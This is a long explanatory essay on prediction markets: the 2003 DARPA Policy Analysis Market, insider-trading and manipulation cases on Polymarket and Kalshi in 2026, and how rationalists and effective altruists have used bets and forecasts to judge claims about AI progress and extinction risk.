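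Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, gives another reason to prefer the logarithmic rule. Only this rule lets people bet on one event given another without changing the price of the second. In the Jordan example, a trader who thought the monarchy's chance of falling if the Iraqi regime survived was 50%, not 60%, could bet to correct that figure. The regime's chance of surviving would stay at 50%, and the monarchy's overall chance of falling would drop from 35% to 30%.

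A hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ combinations of answers, far too many for a computer to store a price for each. Net Exchange spent most of its second phase building a version that could handle them. It budgeted $50,000 for the subsidy and so limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

### Two days in July

By July 2003 the website was up, and registration was due to open on 1 August. Senator Byron Dorgan read aloud from the site that trading would begin on 1 October and that the organisers hoped for 10,000 traders. Hanson says that by then the organisers had scaled back the plan because of doubts about funding. They now intended to start with a hundred testers in September, each with $100 from the project, and to open trading to the public in January 2004.

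On 28 July Dorgan and Senator Ron Wyden held a press conference. In a speech to the Senate later that day, *DARPA and the Futures Market*, Dorgan (2003) listed some of the events that people could bet on: the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of the king of Jordan, a biological attack on Israel and a North Korean missile launch. He called the plan "unbelievably stupid". In a letter to the Pentagon quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2003), the two senators described "terrorism betting parlors" as "wasteful" and "repugnant".

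Hanson traces the trouble to the website. Polk had made a sample screen for the site's background and included the Arafat assassination and the North Korean attack to add colour. CBS News' *Poindexter Quits Over Betting Flap* reported that Poindexter also blamed a contractor for "extremely bad examples that had not been approved". But the Pentagon had used similar examples itself. In May, DARPA had described FutureMAP to Congress using the example of a forecast of a biological attack on Israel.

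Hanson calls the senators' charge false, saying that the team did not plan markets on individual attacks. Polk told reporters that PAM "was never billed as a market in terrorism", but according to the same news report, the plans included some contracts on specific events such as an attack, an assassination or a coup. Looney, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School who was not involved in the project, thought that such contracts would probably never have appeared. The senators mistook these contracts for PAM's main purpose, but they did not make them up, and forecasts of casualties were part of the core design.

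On 29 July, Paul Wolfowitz, the Pentagon's second-in-command, told a Senate hearing that he was as shocked as the senators were, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism*. DARPA withdrew the same day. Hanson complains that nobody in Congress had asked the team whether the accusations were correct, or whether it could drop the offending parts. Cost is unlikely to have been the main reason for the cancellation. *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), from Ron Wyden's office, describes an $8 million programme, but the $8 million was a request for future years, and Looney put the cost of launching PAM at perhaps less than $1 million.

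Sources disagree about when Poindexter left. Hanson writes that he resigned the day after the cancellation, and Wyden's office was already referring to his resignation on 31 July. By then, however, an unnamed defence official had said that Poindexter would offer to resign within a few weeks, as The Washington Times (2003) reported. The official added that Poindexter realised the old scandal prevented his ideas from getting a calm hearing. His resignation letter was dated 12 August and gave 29 August as his last day, a date that Nextgov's *Poindexter leaving DARPA* (2003) confirms. In late September Congress closed his office and let only a few of its projects move elsewhere.

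### Were the objections sound?

Dorgan's moral objection applied whether or not the market would work. In a newspaper letter, *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market* (2003), he called it "disgusting" for the government to promote bets on how many American soldiers would die. Traders in oil and shares can already profit from violence, but nobody there asks the public to bet on deaths. With PAM, the government would have written the questions and subsidised the betting. Even people willing to accept this to save lives would have wanted evidence that PAM could save any, and there was none yet.

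Some critics feared that terrorists would bet on an attack and then carry it out. This would have been a poor way to make money, because bets were small and traders could win at most $50,000 in total from the market maker. As Looney points out, a terrorist could already profit from an attack by betting against airline shares. The limits also made the market less useful, since someone who knew about a coup would have little reason to risk exposure for a few hundred dollars.

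Small stakes also make a price cheap to distort. In the example above, anyone could move the forecast by ten points for $22.31, and a foreign government could afford to do that repeatedly. The distortion would last only if nobody found it worthwhile to trade the other way. Net Exchange's team had started experiments on manipulation at the outset, but DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) still listed manipulation by adversaries as an unsolved problem. In the study that Hanson, Porter and Ryan Oprea published in 2006, some traders earned a bonus for pushing the price in one direction. The final prices were as accurate as those in markets without such traders, because the other traders allowed for the bias. This is useful evidence, but Hanson was testing his own proposal, and a student with a small bonus is a weak stand-in for a government trying to mislead the Pentagon.

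DARPA raised another problem, which the public debate mostly missed. If the price of a contract on an attack rises and the authorities then prevent the attack, the traders who gave the warning lose their bets. Traders who expect the government to act on the price therefore have less reason to buy. Forecasts of economic growth or general instability have much less of this problem, which is a reason to prefer the broad measures that made up most of PAM.

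Looney doubted that markets were reliable enough for intelligence work. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors quickly singled out Morton Thiokol, which had made the faulty part. Economists who studied the episode could not explain how investors knew. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, shares in the firm that now owned Thiokol fell by more than 11%, while shares in Lockheed Martin, which made the fuel tank that investigators came to suspect, fell by about 3%. Traders may have remembered the earlier disaster. Two cases are too few to show how often markets identify the right company, but the Columbia case is a reason not to rely on the Challenger one.

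Hanson later studied the press coverage and found that better-informed articles were more favourable to PAM, which he takes as a sign that ignorance drove the outrage. Ignorance probably played a part, since many people thought the market was mainly for betting on assassinations. But reporters who learned more about the project may have learned it from the people who built it, including Hanson. Someone could also understand the design and still object to a government running such a market.

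### The markets of 2026

Most of PAM's defenders kept arguing for prediction markets. In *The Promise of Prediction Markets* (Arrow, Forsythe and colleagues, 2008), a statement in *Science*, 22 scholars including Hanson, Ledyard and Justin Wolfers asked American regulators to exempt some small-stakes markets from gambling laws (Overcoming Bias, *Lobbying for Prediction Markets*). Kalshi and Polymarket, the companies that now dominate the business, take much larger bets.

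In April 2026 prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an American special forces soldier, with betting on a raid he had helped plan. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* says he used Polymarket to bet about $33,034 on events such as the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces captured Maduro on 3 January, and Van Dyke allegedly made $409,881. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 7 December, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026). His thirteen bets averaged about $2,500 each, far more than PAM would have allowed.

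Critics in 2003 worried that enemies would attack to win a bet. Prosecutors do not allege that anyone launched this raid for that reason. The case instead points to the danger that bets by people who know about a secret operation can move the price and warn the target. PAM's designers wanted prices to reveal what people in the Middle East knew, but prices in an open market can also reveal American secrets.

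Traders other than Van Dyke have also come under suspicion. In August, Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026) described the company's referrals, though a referral does not establish guilt. In October, Kalshi was examining a handful of bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026). Those bets were small, so limits like PAM's may reduce what insiders can win without keeping them away.

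Bettors have also tried to change how events are reported. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about Iranian strikes, and its rules excluded missiles that Israel had intercepted. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) describes how gamblers pressed Fabian to rewrite the story. One of them, who spoke of losing $900,000, threatened his life. The experiments on manipulation tested attempts to distort the price, so they do not cover attempts like this one to distort the resolution. The Economist Intelligence Unit would have faced the same pressure, though over much smaller sums.

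Ben Recht, who teaches a seminar on forecasting, goes further in *No One Buys Corn in the Corn Market* (2026), arguing that these companies exist entirely for gambling and that their prices are not probabilities in any reasonable sense. The second claim is too strong, because Kalshi's prices closely track how often events happen, but accurate prices alone do not show that anyone makes better decisions with them.

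Wolfers defended PAM in a newspaper article two days after its cancellation. In July 2026 he reconsidered his position in *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become*, an issue of his newsletter, Platypus Economics. He still thinks markets forecast elections better than polls and pundits. But most of the money on Kalshi and Polymarket is now bet on sports, and he calls the result "a backdoor sportsbook". As a teenager he worked for bookmakers in Australia, where he saw a colleague go from a first $5 bet to stealing from his family within months.

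Wolfers also worries about insiders. A White House teleprompter operator made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on words he was about to scroll onto the president's screen. Hanson welcomes informed traders because they make prices more accurate. Wolfers points out that if ordinary traders suspect they are betting against such a person, they may stop trading, and the market can stop working. He thinks sensible regulation could fix this. A subsidised market maker like the one Net Exchange was building would keep offering prices even if everyone else left, but its sponsor would then lose money to insiders like the teleprompter operator.

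## How did Hanson's ideas reach rationalists and effective altruists, and do markets help them judge AI claims?

Many rationalists first came across Hanson's ideas on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about correcting errors in one's own thinking. It began in November 2006, and according to LessWrong's history of the community, its main contributors were Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky worked on the risk that a superintelligent AI would not share human goals. After making less progress than he had hoped, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the problem required. His blog posts became the starting material for LessWrong, a community blog that opened in February 2009. By then, the topics on Overcoming Bias had broadened, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, and it became Hanson's personal blog.

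In late 2008 the two men debated there whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, and might go from modest to far beyond human ability too fast for anyone to respond. Hanson answered that earlier leaps in growth, such as farming and industry, had come from many innovations that spread between competitors, and he expected the same of AI.

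Idea futures were meant for disputes like this one, but these two theories were hard to turn into contracts. Both were consistent with years of unremarkable progress before the event in question, and if Yudkowsky was right, there might be nobody alive afterwards to settle the contracts.

### Betting as a test of belief

Rationalists treat a probability as a description of someone's state of mind, so they can put a 10% chance on a nuclear war this century even though nobody can rerun the century to count how often one happens. In a 2007 post on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky told readers to ask what any belief led them to expect. In 2012 Alex Tabarrok, another George Mason economist, called a bet "a tax on bullshit". A bet goes further than Yudkowsky's question by making a wrong expectation cost money.

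A single bet shows that someone is sincere enough to risk money, but it takes many bets to show whether their probabilities are any good. Most of the community's bets on AI have been single ones between acquaintances. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a typical case. The bettor arranged the terms on Twitter, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to judge any dispute. The other party, Michael Vassar, asked the bettor by email how winning such bets could get people to change their minds.

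Sometimes a bet does have that effect. In 2022, one forecaster bet against rapid AI progress. The next year he announced that he would probably lose, and that any win would be on a technicality.

The terms of a bet can also end up not matching the disagreement behind it. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt stood to win $25,000 from Marcus if the market crashed by the end of 2026 and to lose $5,000 if it did not, so he would break even if the chance of a crash was one in six. They defined a crash as at least two of three things: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion in any quarter. A steep fall in share prices, which many people would call a crash, would not have counted. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025. A comment on the LessWrong version of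 the post points out that Marcus can no longer lose, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already passed their revenue thresholds for 2025 and 2026.

### Hanson, Tetlock and the funders

Effective altruists also heard from Hanson directly. The charity evaluator GiveWell, whose staff were then building the funder Open Philanthropy, interviewed him for *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014). He suggested that an aid organisation could use decision markets to compare projects, for example by asking traders how much a water purification scheme would reduce deaths in a region. He said research on prediction markets was easier to fund than useful applications, and the main obstacle was organisations' reluctance to use them. He suspected managers did not want to share privileged information.

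At the time, Hanson was running a team in a forecasting tournament that cost IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, about $10 million a year. He thought the money would do more good in markets that helped organisations make decisions. But the tournament established the reputation of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's rival approach. Hanson suggested that GiveWell talk to Tetlock.

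Tetlock had come to forecasting separately. In the 1980s he noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He began asking experts for probabilities and scoring the answers. In the IARPA tournament, his team identified "superforecasters", who did consistently better than others, and combined their estimates without needing them to trade.

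Much of effective altruists' funding for forecasting went to work of Tetlock's kind. Open Philanthropy supported Metaculus, which pools users' probability estimates, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found. According to Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the institute was still one of the field's leaders in November 2026. Manifold, which received an early grant from Alexander's grants programme, is closer to Hanson's design because its users trade, though with play money. When Alexander describes how to explain superforecasters to an outsider, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), he refers the outsider to Tetlock's book.

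Hanson's influence is easiest to trace in market design. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) describe his scoring rule as the foundation of their mechanism, and LessWrong users still propose improvements to "idea futures" under that name. Tetlock did at least as much as Hanson to encourage rationalists and effective altruists to score forecasts and admire good forecasters.

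Futarchy itself has had a cooler reception. In 2021 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the community should not spend money promoting it. The critic said an official measure of welfare would invite manipulation. If it included surveys of happiness, for example, companies would have a reason to influence the answers. The critic also objected that rich traders' beliefs would count for more than poor traders', even on policies about poverty. Supporters had reasoned that even a small chance of improving all policymaking was worth a lot, and the critic replied that a badly implemented futarchy could be much worse than ordinary democracy. The critic did think decision markets might usefully inform voters.

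### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The best-known bet on AI among rationalists had no money at stake. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress, looked for something they could both predict. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six hard problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025 at more than 16%, while Christiano put it at less than 8%. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem.

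The stake was "1 bit of epistemic credit". Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so if it happened, an observer who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, a factor of two, or one bit. If it did not happen, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%, a ratio of about 1.1. One reader thought doubling Yudkowsky's credit was too generous and would have multiplied it by 1.05, because neither man had put much work into the question.

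In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won. Neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result revealed little about AI, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had done. With a slightly different set of problems, the same systems could have missed gold. Christiano had said in advance that he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40% if he lost. But he also called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky had looked for questions closer to their real disagreement and found none that would resolve "before the end of days".

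A Manifold market on the same question recorded what a larger group thought. In early 2022 one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, while complaining that the bet would tie up his play money for years. Even at 40%, the market was much closer to the outcome than Christiano was, and well above the minimum that Yudkowsky had committed to. The price was about 69% in July 2024, after a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard, but had fallen to 45% shortly before the 2025 contest. The announcements raised it to 93%, and the market resolved to yes after Christiano conceded.

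The price fell even though AI became much better at mathematics that year. The outcome also depended on whether a company entered the contest, finished its system beforehand, kept to the time limits and published the result, and some traders gave considerable weight to the possibility that no company would bother. The price therefore combined a forecast of what AI could do with a guess about what companies would choose to do, and nobody could separate the two from the price alone.

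### Hanson's own bets

Hanson has made bets about AI, usually against dramatic change. In December 2014, Elon Musk was warning of serious danger within five to ten years, and others expected software to take over many more jobs. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) reasoned that such software would need a lot of hardware. Computers and electronics made up 1.56% of the American economy in 2012, and he offered 20-to-1 odds that the figure would not rise above 5% by 2025. One person took the bet for $50. Hanson also staked $1,200 against $100 from the blogger Chris Hallquist that the share of American income going to workers, then about 58%, would not fall below 40% by 2025.

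On 1 January 2025 Hanson added a note saying that he had won the bet with Hallquist but could not find him. Even if Hallquist had paid, Hanson would have earned $100 on a $1,200 stake over ten years, or about 0.8% a year. Betting against an unlikely event is a poor way to make a profit, which is one reason to read such offers as public statements of confidence.

Hanson was right about wages, and the bet was a fair test of the claim that automation would soon displace most labour, but it was weak evidence of how capable AI would become. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he went further, saying that the current AI boom did not look different from earlier ones and that AI risk took up far too large a share of the attention of people thinking seriously about the future. He added that "probably now isn't the right time" to work on it. Those judgments look much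 weaker after the advances of 2025 and 2026. His economic bets were still sound, because new abilities may take years to affect wages and the labour share.

### A field where forecasts run slow

*Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok 2026) describes a study of about one million questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts were well calibrated overall but had consistent errors in some important areas.

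Good forecasters seem to have been wrong about AI in the same direction year after year, which Alexander calls a "forecasting anomaly". In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven mathematics problems, by the end of the year. OpenAI's agents solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, by September. In November an AI-assisted proof settled another, the Riemann hypothesis. "Forecasters still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier," Yudkowsky wrote, as quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

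Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares many such forecasts with what happened over eighteen months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, but closer to the truth.

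These misses are related, because one unexpectedly fast year of AI progress would make dozens of forecasts too low at once. A long list of errors may therefore amount to a single mistake about the overall trend. Most of the forecasts came from surveys and panels, so they do not show that a well-funded market would have done equally badly, but the errors do undermine the assumption that someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections and wars will forecast AI reliably. The same forecasters did well on the wider economy. Most expected AI to have little effect on growth or employment so far, and that has been correct.

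Rationalists do not always defer to forecasts either. Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI, enforced by verifying what data centres do. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. His allies were putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided the question was probably outside the systems' competence. He may be right, given the record on AI, but he admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasts the first time they conflicted with his views.

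### Bets nobody can collect

Some of the claims that matter most to these communities concern human extinction, which a normal contract cannot price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2030. Even a buyer who puts the chance at 50% would find it worthless, because she would not be alive to collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives is worth about as much as a safe dollar paid on the same date, because the safe dollar would also be useless if humanity did not survive. Both prices would imply almost no risk, whatever traders believed. The Effective Altruism Forum's critic of futarchy argued that decision markets would therefore give too little weight to the risk that a policy might end the world.

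One partial solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If AI does end the world by then, Yudkowsky will have had the use of the money and will never have to repay it.

This is a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives. Over thirteen years, doubling the money after inflation means an interest rate of about 5.5% a year. Suppose that p is the chance of extinction and that Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at a rate of r above inflation. The bet breaks even for him when

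(1 − p) × 200 = 100 × (1 + r)¹³

If r is zero, Yudkowsky needs p to be above 50% for the bet to pay. If r is 2%, he needs p to be above only 35%, and if r is 5.5% or more, he gains at any p above zero. Someone who knows the bet's terms but not Yudkowsky's interest rate can therefore conclude very little about his probability of extinction. Caplan's probability is also hard to infer, since he might believe there is a modest risk of extinction and still take the bet for a good rate of interest.

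A market also could not easily scale up this arrangement. An exchange normally makes traders deposit enough to cover their losses, but if Yudkowsky had to deposit $200, receiving $100 early would not help him. Caplan has to trust him to pay, and few strangers would lend large sums on trust to people who expect the world to end.

Another approach is to bet on what should happen before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought that Christiano's gradual view made it more likely that the world economy would double within some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on this, but Yudkowsky would win only when the end looked less than four years away, and he would find it hard to win before 2045 unless the world ended.

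### Questions nobody can settle

Even the Olympiad bet needed elaborate rules, although the contest has an official marking scheme. On the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano later explained that he would give no partial credit, would allow 4.5 hours for each day's problems, and would not let a company make a hundred attempts and report the best. He had been predicting a system built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had spoken of an ability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano would have put the probability at about 10% instead of 8% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of that year.

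Two contracts about AI and the same Millennium problem can reasonably be settled very differently. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but that OpenAI said it would not seek the $1 million prize. A contract on AI solving the problem should pay, while one on an AI company collecting the prize might never pay.

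Alexander hopes that AI forecasters will avoid some of these difficulties. People can ask an AI forecaster the question they actually mean, without worrying that a trader will exploit the wording. But evidence that these systems are accurate comes mainly from questions with clear answers. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

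Other designs try to settle a vague question from within the market. In an evidence market, traders who disagree about which of two AI models is better at a task also submit test questions. After a set number of questions, the market picks a winner at random, with better odds for the model that answered more of them. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions and model B answers 40. With one setting of the formula, A has an 88% chance of being declared the winner. One more answer for A would raise that to about 89%. The formula keeps this change small so that a trader has little reason to hide a question that hurts her side. Hossain and colleagues prove that honest trading is then close to the best strategy, given their assumptions. But someone still has to check the questions, and they give that job mainly to a language model. The contract also pays according to how the models perform on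 whatever questions traders chose to submit.

Broader theories, such as the claim that language models can generalise to situations unlike their training data, are harder still to judge because no single test would show whether they are true. Klett (2026), in *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science*, objects that Hanson's idea futures would have to wait for scientists to agree, and that those in young fields such as AI safety may not. His alternative, posted on LessWrong on 12 November 2026, is to trade contracts on a theory without ever settling them.

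Klett would pair this perpetual contract with short-lived markets on particular experiments. Suppose a researcher plans to test whether the model Qwen 4 has generalised its mathematical skills. She opens a market on the result and may trade on it herself once she knows the answer. Before starting, she must commit to spending her profits on options on the perpetual contract. If Qwen succeeds, she buys options that gain when the contract's price rises, and if it fails, she buys options that gain when the price falls. The dealers who sell her these options protect themselves by buying the perpetual contract in the first case and selling it in the second, which moves its price. Traders who expect more successes of this kind therefore have a reason to buy the contract now.

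The design gives researchers a reason to run experiments whose results others will replicate, but the price may not reflect whether a claim is true. In Hanson's Mars example, a coupon eventually pays a dollar or nothing, so a trader who is right can ignore what everyone else thinks and wait. A holder of Klett's contract gets money only by selling it. If she correctly believes that language models do not generalise, but researchers keep running easy tests that the models pass, the price will rise and she will lose. Klett expects options based on uninformative experiments to be worth little, because later results will not support them. That protects against a fluke result, but not against a flaw that many experiments share. If every laboratory uses test questions that also appeared in the training data, their results will agree and they will all profit.

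Trading may also be hard to start. Ordinary traders in an experiment market know that the researcher will bet against them already knowing the result. Klett thinks they will take part anyway because the result affects the price of the larger contract, but this requires the larger contract to be actively traded already. AI forecasters could supply the trading, according to the one early reply. They might keep prices moving, but they would have no final payment to trade toward either.
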